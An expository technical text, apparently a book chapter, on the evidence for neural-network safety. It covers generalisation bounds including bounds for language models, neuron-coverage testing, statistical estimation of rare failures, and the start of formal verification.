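Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proposed an explanation for why networks often perform well with far fewer training examples than weights. Training usually pushes a network's output well away from zero, towards +1 or −1, so we can count the training examples it gets right by a clear margin γ. Bartlett proved that the true error rate is at most the share of training examples that miss this margin, plus a term that depends on the size of the weights and hardly at all on their number.

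His networks have smooth units, and the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most *A*. A smooth unit with small weights responds almost in proportion to its inputs, so a network made of such units behaves much like a simple linear formula, even if it has a great many units. For a network with *L* layers, *n* inputs and *m* training examples, the extra term is of order

(c*A*)^(*L*(*L* + 1)/2) × √(ln *n* / *m*)

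where c is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. The result supports two habits that developers already had, penalising large weights and stopping training early.

This bound doesn't give a usable number, though. In a network with three layers, doubling *A* multiplies the extra term by 64. Dziugaite and Roy computed a later bound of this type for their trained networks and found it vacuous. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, tried a recent version on two ordinary image networks. The upper bounds on the error rate were 314 million per cent on MNIST and 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which keeps enlarging the weights.

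### Short descriptions

The union bound gave every candidate an equal share of the permitted error probability α, but engineers can instead give each candidate *h* any share P(*h*), as long as they choose the shares before seeing the data and the shares add up to no more than 1. In the formulas, ln(1/P(*h*)) then replaces ln|H|, so a candidate with a larger share gets a tighter limit.

One way to set the shares is to favour networks with short descriptions. If a network takes *b* bits to write down in some agreed code, its share is 2⁻ᵇ, and ln(1/P(*h*)) is about 0.69*b*. The number of weights no longer appears in the bound, so a network with ten million weights counts as simple if a short file is enough to reconstruct them. A network that has memorised random labels must contain those labels in some form, so it can't have a short description.

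The file has to be very short to give a low limit. With 50,000 training examples and no training errors, the 95 per cent limit is (0.69*b* + 3)/50,000, where *b* is the file's length in bits. For a limit of 1 per cent, *b* can be at most about 720 bits, or 90 bytes. For 0.1 per cent, it can be at most 68 bits, about the size of two ordinary weights.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which are older than the compression method, extend the idea to a randomised network that draws its weights afresh for each input from a distribution Q around the trained values. If all the weights in a wide region work about equally well, nobody needs to specify them precisely, and this saves bits. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence *K* between Q and a distribution P chosen before training, which roughly measures how much more precisely Q pins down the weights than P did. If ê is the randomised network's average training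 error and *e* its true error rate, then with probability 1 − α

ê ln(ê/*e*) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − *e*)) ≤ (*K* + ln(*m*/α)) / (*m* − 1)

Dziugaite and Roy started from a trained network and adjusted Q to make this limit on *e* as low as possible. For the network with 600 hidden units, ê was 2.8 per cent and *K* was 5,144. With 55,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.094, and the largest *e* that satisfies the inequality is about 16 per cent. With random labels, *K* rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. The bound can therefore differ between two networks with the same structure, whereas a count of weights would be the same for both.

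Across six network structures, Dziugaite and Roy's bounds ranged from 16 to 22 per cent, while limits from held-out data were around 3 per cent. The bounds also apply only to the randomised networks, which made about twice as many test errors as the original ones. Dziugaite and Roy did not claim to have fully explained the networks' success, and they thought theorists would be surprised by any bound below 100 per cent.

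*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed standard image networks and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size, though it calls them "far from tight". For ImageNet, the upper bound on the error rate was 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing among a thousand categories.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further. They started from random weights, trained them only along a small number of random directions, and rounded the distance along each direction to one of a few values. The random seed and this short list of rounded distances are enough to rebuild every weight. The paper's upper bounds on the error rate were 11.6 per cent for MNIST, 58.2 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 93.5 per cent for ImageNet.

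The bounds fall to 1.4, 16.6 and 40.9 per cent if part of the training data is used to choose P. This is legitimate as long as the bound itself uses only the rest of the data, but the rest then works much like a held-out test set. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues took the network trained on the first part alone and applied Hoeffding's formula to its errors on the rest. The resulting bound was at least as good as the bounds of this type in earlier papers. They conclude that only bounds with a P chosen without any data help to explain why networks generalise.

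Another criticism comes from *Position* (2025), which examines how fragile such bounds are. Most of the value of Lotfi and colleagues' compression bound comes from training errors that the compression causes, and the complexity term barely changes as the training set grows. The bound may therefore reflect the quality of the compression more than why the original network succeeded.

### The newest bounds beside a held-out test

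A compressed or randomised network is usually not the one that anybody wants to use. Bazinet and colleagues get round this with a second network, called a surrogate, that is simple enough for a good bound. When the original network is wrong about an input, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree, so

error rate of the original ≤ error rate of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

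A bound from training data limits the first term. The second is bounded by running both networks on images that neither has trained on and applying the exact binomial limit to the number of disagreements. These images don't need labels.

The original networks had test errors of 0.50 per cent on MNIST and 5.84 per cent on CIFAR-10. Each test set contains 10,000 images, so these figures correspond to 50 and 584 errors. The exact held-out limit for each network follows from these counts. All limits below are at 99 per cent confidence.

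| Basis of the limit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test of the original network | 0.69% | 6.4% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate with a short description | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomised surrogate (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate that depends on a few chosen examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |

The tightest of the four bounds is in effect another held-out test, as Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge, because the surrogate trains on a random subset of the images and the bound is calculated from its errors on the rest. The tightest bound that doesn't use held-out images this way is five times as large as the bound from an ordinary held-out test on MNIST, and over four times as large on CIFAR-10.

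Even these figures make the argument from training data look stronger than it is, because the bounds are tightest when the network learns almost nothing from the data that the bound uses. Before computing the PAC-Bayes bound for CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate on 60 or 70 per cent of the training set. Training on the remaining images gave a *K* of only 1.6, compared with 5,144 in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment. For the compression bound, they trained the surrogate on half of the images first, and describing what it learned from the rest took about 30 bytes. An extensive search found that the best settings were ones where this second stage improved the surrogate only marginally, if at all.

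### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from many thousands of possibilities. Researchers measure its error in bits per token. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its error on that token is three bits. Guessing at random among the tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives an average error of 15.6 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues published the first bounds for language models that improve on random guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples because successive tokens depend on each other. To make the model's description short enough for a useful bound, they trained a version of GPT-2 with few adjustable parameters. Its bound was 12.1 bits, close to the 10.5 measured on validation data, but this compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 measured 4.4 bits, and its bound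 was 70.8, which is worse than random guessing.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived bounds that count individual tokens as data points. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the description of the network can be billions of bits long and the bound can still guarantee a lower loss than random guessing, which loses 15 bits per token. Rounding each weight to about two bits makes the description short enough.

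| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on wrong first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |

The largest model predicts text best but has the worst bound, so choosing a model by its bound would mean rejecting the best one. At two bits per weight, the formula adds roughly 6 percentage points to the error rate of the smallest model and 20 to that of the largest.

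A more serious restriction for assurance is that the bound covers new continuations of passages already in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues state that it does not extend to new passages, which a chatbot user nearly always writes. They argue that the bound is still informative because there are too many possible continuations for memorising to be enough. In smaller models, an estimate of the bounded quantity also closely tracked performance on other tasks, but this correlation is empirical and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

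A wrong first guess at the next word is also not a safety failure. Several words can usually follow a sentence's opening, so even an ideal model would often guess wrong. A model can predict text very well and still give dangerous advice.

More recent work has mostly tried to explain why large models generalise. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) considers models with one weight for every 20 training tokens, about the best ratio for a given amount of computing. It proves a tighter bound on the same token-level quantity by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical example, the training loss is about 2.9 bits, and under the bound the loss on new tokens can be at most 2.6 bits higher. As models grow, the loss varies less and rounding the weights does less harm, so the guaranteed gap shrinks. The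 work needed models whose weights and training text are both public, and used the Pythia family, which has up to 12 billion weights.

Another approach counts the features a model uses internally, while earlier methods counted the bits in its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.8 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 13.6 bits for Gemma-2B, which has two billion weights. Guessing would give Gemma-2B a loss of 18.0 bits. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 rises to 20.1 bits, which is vacuous. The earlier token-level method gave 7.6 bits for the same GPT-2, though the two methods may not bound exactly the same quantity.

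Developers now train finished language models further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to this stage. Its description covers only the change in the weights, because the original model was fixed beforehand and adds nothing to the description's length. A bound on the share of problems solved could suit assurance better than a bound on next-token prediction, since it is closer to a bound on the failure rate. A company that adapts a public model to its own task can also describe only the change in the weights, provided that the company's data played no part in training the public model.

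### What a looser bound adds

If a bound is several times looser than a held-out limit on the same data, an engineer who only wants the lowest defensible error rate should use the held-out test. Developers might prefer the bound because, unlike a held-out test, it stays reliable with repeated use. It holds for all candidate networks at once, so they can look at the training data as often as they like and choose a network by any method without invalidating the limit.

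A bound based on training data doesn't require a held-out test set, so all the labelled examples can go into training. This would be useful for a rare disease with only 500 labelled scans, but the bounds are weakest on small datasets. If a network makes no errors on those 500 scans and can be described in only 100 bits, the bound on its error rate is 14 per cent. Testing it on 100 held-out scans without an error would give a bound of 3 per cent at the same confidence.

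The strongest argument for these bounds is that they help explain why networks succeed. Lotfi and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on images with scrambled pixels are harder to compress and have worse bounds. Their first study of language models found the same for text with the words in random order. These results support the view that networks succeed because real data contain regularities, and that training tends to find simple descriptions of them. This is a reason to expect a well-trained network to do better than its number of weights suggests, but an assessor can't determine from it how much better.

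Compression bounds use the values of the trained weights, but only to measure how briefly the weights can be described. They do not depend on what the weights do with a particular input, so they do not provide structural assurance. They limit average error over the distribution that supplied the training data. If that distribution does not include foggy coasts, a compression bound is no safer to rely on there than a limit computed from held-out data.

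Bazinet and colleagues' limit on disagreement between two networks may be more useful for assurance than the bounds themselves. It applies to any two networks, including two versions of the same product, and needs no labels. They stored each weight of two language models that classify product reviews in only 4 bits, and showed that the error rate rose by at most about 2 percentage points. A safety claim would need a far smaller figure, but recorded inputs are easy to collect. If the old and new versions agree on three million independent inputs from the operational profile, then with 95 per cent confidence the new version's error rate is at most one in a million higher. Engineers who shrink a network to fit a smaller chip could therefore reuse evidence from the original. This would probably not work after retraining, because two separately trained networks rarely agree so closely.

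## Using the network's internals to choose tests and estimate rare failures

Held-out tests and generalisation bounds do not account for what happens inside a network as it processes an input, but engineers with access to the network can record the output of every unit. Researchers have used these recordings to look for tests that random sampling would miss and to try to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures.

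### Counting active units

A single test can execute all of a network's code, as it did for the nine-weight engine network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that one random input did this for most of the networks they tried, while activating less than 10 per cent of the units. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of units, or neurons, active on at least one test in a set. A unit is active on an input if its output exceeds a threshold, such as zero.

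For an example with four units, take the two hidden units of the engine network, with their untrained weights, and add a second layer of two:

h₁ = max(0, 0.5*s* + 0.3*f* − 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.4*s* + 0.8*f* + 0.1)

g₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

g₂ = max(0, 2h₂ − h₁)

| Test | Speed *s* | Fuel flow *f* | h₁ | h₂ | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
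| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.08 |

Test A activates three of the four units, so its coverage is 75 per cent. Adding test C brings coverage to 100 per cent, so B and D cannot increase it further. Coverage also depends on the threshold. For tests A and C together, it drops to 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.25 and to 25 per cent at 0.3.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, considered neuron coverage too weak because a few training inputs can bring it to 100 per cent. They adapted MC/DC, aviation's strictest coverage rule, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. In their version, each unit is a decision, and the units that feed it are its conditions. If h₁ feeds g₁, two tests cover the pair (h₁, g₁) when both units switch on or off from one test to the other while every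 other unit in h₁'s layer keeps its on/off state.

The example has four such pairs. Between A and C, h₁ switches off, h₂ stays on, and both g₁ and g₂ switch, so these two tests cover two pairs, or 50 per cent. The tester also needs B and D to cover the pairs that start from h₂. Between B and D, h₂ switches, h₁ stays on, and both g₁ and g₂ switch. No set of three tests could cover all four pairs. Sun and colleagues also define three variants that count a large change in a unit's value as well as a switch.

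Both teams wrote programs that generate tests to raise coverage. A network of max units reduces to linear equations once every unit's on or off state is fixed, so Sun and colleagues used a standard solver to find the closest input that covers a given pair. On ten small MNIST networks, they covered 87 to 100 per cent of the pairs. In 6 to 19 per cent of the test pairs, one image was an adversarial version of the other, which they took as evidence that the criteria help find faults.

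To detect wrong answers, Pei and colleagues looked for disagreements among several networks trained for the same task. Their program starts from an unlabelled image and changes it step by step, to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a unit that no test has activated yet. Running on a laptop, it found one disagreement per second on average. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left, but when the program darkened the picture slightly, the network turned right into a guardrail. This method finds real errors with little computation, but it cannot find errors that all the networks share.

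### Why an active unit tells less than an executed statement

A programmer writes each statement for a purpose, so a test that runs the statement tests some intended behaviour. If no test runs it, the tests can't reveal a fault in it. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, explain why this reasoning may not apply to neural networks. Programs mostly behave in discrete steps, so covering a new statement suggests that the test exercised a new function. A network behaves continuously, and its behaviour may depend more on the whole pattern of activations than on whether any one unit is active.

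In the four-unit example, test A activates h₁ at 0.45, so neuron coverage counts h₁ as covered. If the network goes wrong only when h₁ is above 0.6, the measure doesn't show that a test is missing. Later criteria divide each unit's range into sections and require a test for each section. That would help here, but an error may depend on a combination of values in many units.

In conventional testing, testers can also trace a coverage gap back to the requirements. They can't do this when they find that h₁ was never active, because no requirement corresponds to h₁. Testers also usually write tests first and measure coverage afterwards, but in much of the research on networks, researchers instead create inputs specifically to raise the coverage figure.

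### What the experiments found

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for the early successes. Adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space these criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse there. The programs that raised coverage were also searching for adversarial examples, and that search, rather than the higher coverage, probably found the faults. Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their solver looked for the closest pair of images each time.

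In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues separated the two effects. They took two standard methods for finding adversarial examples and added an adjustable term that rewards a wider spread of activations. They used eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering to generate 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. They then compared each set's coverage with how many errors it caused, how natural its images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes.

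| Property of the tests | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising neuron coverage was more likely to make the tests worse than better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using it as the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

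To find out whether tests with higher coverage lead to better networks, Yan and colleagues retrained eight networks on generated tests with different levels of coverage. They found no steady relation between coverage and accuracy on adversarial examples. Retraining on coverage-guided tests made a network more robust to the kinds of change used in those tests, such as blurring, but not to a standard gradient-based adversarial attack. Retraining on that attack did not protect against the coverage-guided changes. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed Yan and colleagues' conclusion that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones.

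Other comparisons had similar results. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measured the correlation between seven coverage criteria and the number of faults found, across six combinations of network and dataset and five sizes of test set. Few of the 210 results were significant positive correlations, and no criterion had them consistently. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports weak correlations between coverage and measures of fairness.

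Conventional code coverage may be a weaker standard than it appears. Yan and colleagues consider its link with software quality well established, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage, like neuron coverage, correlates poorly with finding defects. But aviation uses code coverage to find unexplained code, not to predict failures. Researchers have not found an equivalent use for neuron coverage.

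Yuan and colleagues made the main attempt to revive neuron coverage in 2023 with a criterion called NLC. It uses no thresholds and measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good criterion, which only NLC met, and it did better than its rivals in their experiments. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reply in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC lacks more basic properties. For example, if two tests give a unit the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though no test was removed.

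Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the figure. The result then depends on the order of the tests. The final figure is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, and 100 if +10 and −10 do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC, because Yuan and colleagues ranked sets of tests by their assumed diversity, which is not the same as coverage.

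Kim and colleagues describe a criterion with better results, Input Domain Coverage, which divides up the inputs and ignores the network's units. It uses a separate network to summarise each input by a few features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. A careful tester does something similar when listing weather, lighting and types of road user. The resulting score correlates strongly with fault detection.

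According to *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), criteria like neuron coverage and the MC/DC variants are more likely to enter certification because they resemble established ones. But on the present evidence, an assessor should give a coverage percentage very little weight. A unit that is often active in service but was never active in testing might still be worth investigating, since it could respond to something the test set lacks.

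### Dividing inputs into classes

Coverage criteria produce a percentage with no known relation to the failure rate. Grey-box statistical testing tries to use a network's internals to calculate a limit on the error rate. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for freight trains that run with no staff on board and must detect obstacles on open track. The aircraft maker Airbus led the project, and the researchers hope to transfer the method to automatic taxiing, take-off and landing.

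The method starts with a trained convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights all over an image. A mathematical analysis of the network's layers divides all possible images into classes that the network processes in an equivalent way. Statistical tests based on these classes then estimate the probability of a dangerous classification error, with an upper confidence limit. If the limit is too high, the developers train the network further and test it again. A model of the whole detection system then uses the resulting error probability to calculate how often the system would create a hazard.

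For trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if the system uses only cameras. This rate applies to a whole system of three modules with two channels each, not to a single network. All three modules must agree, or the train falls back to a safe state. The calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently. If each of three modules misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion obstacles. If fog hides one obstacle in 100,000 from all three, that rate is 10,000 times higher.

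Classes can greatly reduce testing if each one is uniform, meaning that the network is either right about all its images or wrong about all of them. One test per class is then enough, so 1,000 classes require only 1,000 tests. Without uniformity, the zero-failure rule still requires about three million random tests for a failure-rate limit of one in a million, however the engineers divide the inputs.

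Engineers can use a network's internals to find which images it treats alike, but not which images should get the same answer. If a person lying on the track produces nearly the same internal values as bare gravel, the two images may fall into the same class. A test with gravel will then pass, and the missed person will go unnoticed. To justify uniformity, engineers need evidence about the images themselves, such as labelled examples from each class.

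Making the classes smaller reduces this risk but soon produces too many classes to test. One way to define a class is by which units are active. Only five of the four-unit network's 16 conceivable patterns can occur, and within each one the network's output is a linear formula. A network with 100 hidden units has about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. Sun and colleagues considered requiring a test for every pattern and called this criterion computationally intractable.

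### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Someone who wants to estimate a failure rate of one in a billion without running billions of tests has to assume something about the inputs that were not sampled. The methods differ in what they assume. Importance sampling looks where failures are common and then corrects for having done so. If O(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in use, e(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Q is any distribution that can produce every failure, then

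P(failure) = Σ O(*x*) e(*x*) = Σ Q(*x*) × (O(*x*)/Q(*x*)) × e(*x*)

The tester draws inputs from Q, gives each failure the weight O(*x*)/Q(*x*), and averages over all the draws.

The network described earlier takes 10,000 random bits as input and fails when at least 5,300 of them are ones, which happens about once in a billion inputs. Estimating this rate to within about 10 per cent by ordinary sampling would take around 100 billion inputs. If the tester instead makes each bit a one with probability 0.53, about half of the inputs cause failures. After weighting the results to correct for the changed probability, about 700 inputs give the same precision.

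The reduction in tests depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the network also fails when at most 4,720 bits are ones, which happens about once in 90 million inputs. The tester's altered inputs have about 5,300 ones, give or take 50, so they will almost never include such a case. The estimate will still be one in a billion, less than a tenth of the true rate, and its calculated margin of error will be just as small. The formula is correct for this Q, but no feasible number of draws would reveal the missing failures.

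Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure, and here the score can be the number of ones. The tester starts with 1,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth with the most ones, which have at least about 5,064. She randomly changes copies of these, rejecting any change that takes a copy below 5,064. The top tenth of the new set have at least about 5,116 ones, and the next stage reaches 5,155. Each stage divides the estimated probability by ten, so after nine stages it is 10⁻⁹ and the inputs have about 5,300 ones.

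Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied this approach to networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), to estimate how often random changes to an input lead to a wrong answer. A natural score for a classifier is its confidence in the wrong answer minus its confidence in the right one. The method works if this score rises gradually as inputs get closer to a failure and if the random changes spread the copies over all the inputs that score above each level. It would probably miss a failure that nearby inputs' scores don't reveal, such as a backdoor that responds only to an exact key.

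Both methods also require a formula or a program for O(*x*). Engineers can write one for random bits or for noise added to a given photograph, but nobody has one for everything a car's camera will see. The estimate is therefore relevant only to the extent that the chosen model of the inputs matches what the network will encounter in use.

### Extrapolating from what the tests showed

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate how often small language models produce rare output tokens on a precisely defined distribution of inputs. One was importance sampling. The other, which doesn't need to find a single failure, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates it to the values at which the model would output the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate,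 though both methods did better than plain sampling. Extrapolation could still be useful when nobody can find an input that causes the failure, but then there are no failures to check its estimates against.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst cases seen so far to forecast rare failures in full-sized language models. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise with the number of queries. Suppose the highest is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of ten million queries will produce the harmful answer one time in ten.

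Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This helps a company that tests a model on thousands of queries before releasing it to millions of people. But the forecast holds only if the trend continues beyond the data and users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. If someone publishes a new trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the queries change and the forecast no longer applies.

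### A normal curve fitted to confidence scores

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) makes a bolder extrapolation, using only the network's outputs. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for regulators, describes the method, which Levy helped develop. The tester makes many copies of one input with small random changes and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. The tester then uses a standard statistical test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, the tester rescales them with a power transformation and checks again. The tester then uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer will cross a set threshold.

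For example, suppose 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph give confidence scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires a score above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of failure under a normal curve is about one in a billion. The 1,000 samples contain no failure and probably no score above 0.40, so this estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the scores follow a normal curve.

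Even if the shape is right, chance variation in 1,000 samples can make the estimated standard deviation about 4 per cent too high or too low, which puts the estimated failure rate anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 4.5 in a billion. A wrong shape can cause a much larger error. If one random change in 100,000 hides a vital detail and causes a failure, the true rate is 10,000 times the estimate. The chance of seeing even one such change in 1,000 samples is about 1 per cent, so the test for normality would almost certainly miss the problem. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and falsely certify an unsafe system.

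The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 units each. An exact method divides the inputs into ever smaller regions and calculates the true share of changes that cause an error. RoMA took under 16 minutes to produce probabilities within 1 per cent of the exact ones, while the exact method took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger problems. RoMA was also accurate on a language model given texts with random typing errors, even though the scores did not follow a normal distribution. It estimated that 94.44 per cent of the altered texts would still get the right answer, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent.

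In the typing-error test, about one altered text in twenty caused a failure, so the samples contained many failures and the curve had to be accurate only near its middle. An error of one percentage point matters little at that rate, but it is ten million times a target of 10⁻⁹. Two curves that agree to within 1 per cent near the middle can differ by a factor of thousands six standard deviations away. These results support using RoMA to measure fairly common failures quickly, but they don't validate its estimates of failure rates near one in a billion.

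An extension called gRoMA covers a whole category, such as images of pedestrians. It draws random images from the category, runs RoMA on each image that the network classifies correctly, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's formula. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system that must meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 99 per cent confidence. They give no measured failure rate and no sample size, but the formula supplies one. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, the number of images is

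*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a thousand images a second, this would take about 73 million years. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's formula is very conservative. But even the best possible limit of this kind would need about 4.6 billion images, the same as under the zero-failure rule, because on one image in a billion, every small change might cause a failure. RoMA makes the estimate for each image take less computation but doesn't reduce the number of images needed.

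The units in the braking example don't match either, because the target is a rate per hour and gRoMA's result is a probability per altered image. If the network processes ten images a second and each is a separate chance of failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. gRoMA also ignores ordinary errors, such as a pedestrian missed in a clear photograph, because it leaves out images that the network gets wrong before they are altered.

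Engineers can test part of an extrapolation directly. They could fit the curve to 1,000 samples, use it to find the threshold that one score in a million should exceed, and then run ten million more samples. This takes less than three hours for a small network that processes an input in a thousandth of a second. If about ten scores exceed the threshold, the curve is roughly right down to one in a million, and if hundreds do, it is wrong. A limit of one in a billion would still depend on the curve holding at probabilities a thousand times smaller.

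## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a written condition for every input in a stated region. With such a proof, engineers don't have to extrapolate a failure rate for that region. Formal verification provides the strongest structural assurance available because it uses the value of every weight and covers inputs that nobody has tried.

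### Loose bounds and exact cases

The calculation that capped the untrained engine network's output at 0.97 was a small proof of this kind, but the bound was loose. The true maximum is 0.77, at full speed and full fuel flow. The calculation added the effects of the largest value of h₁, which occurs at full speed, and the largest value of h₂, which occurs at zero speed, so the two cannot occur together. The method can therefore prove that the output stays below 0.98 but not that it stays below 0.9, even though both are true.

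An even smaller network shows how to remove the slack. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two max units, which researchers call rectified linear units, or ReLUs:

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

The output *y* is the distance of *x* from zero, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation, the method behind the engine calculation, works through a network layer by layer and keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. Both units here have values between 0 and 1, so it puts *y* between 0 and 2. If an output above 1.5 would be dangerous, these bounds can't rule one out.

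Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the network is safe. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0 and *y* = *x*. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and *y* = −*x*. Every permitted *x* falls into one of these cases, and *y* lies between 0 and 1 in both.

Interval propagation is a relaxation, a simplified description of the network that allows every output the network can produce and some it can't. If the relaxation allows no dangerous output, the network can't produce one. If the relaxation does allow one, the network may or may not be able to produce it. A method is sound if it never "proves" a false condition.

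Tighter relaxations also track how a unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a unit's input *s* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, uses the standard set of straight-line limits on its output *z*:

*z* ≥ 0,  *z* ≥ *s*,  *z* ≤ *u*(*s* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

In the small network, these limits put the first unit at or below (*x* + 1)/2 and the second at or below (1 − *x*)/2. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which is the true maximum, and finding it requires no splitting. But at *x* = 0 the limits allow *y* to be anything up to 1, when its true value is 0. In a deeper network, this looseness would carry over into the limits on the next layer.

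A standard solver can handle each case in which every ReLU is fixed as on or off, as in Sun and colleagues' search for tests. But *n* undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification tools therefore split the problem into cases only when the relaxation is inconclusive, then try the relaxation again on each part.

No cleverer method is likely to avoid the exponential worst case altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode a well-known kind of logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses with three members each, and the task is to make every clause contain at least one true member. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

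1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

is 1 when the clause has a true member and 0 when it has none. A network can add up these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle, along with thousands of equivalent problems in scheduling and logistics. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for over fifty years, and most doubt that it exists. But this concerns the hardest networks, and many real ones are much easier.

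### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

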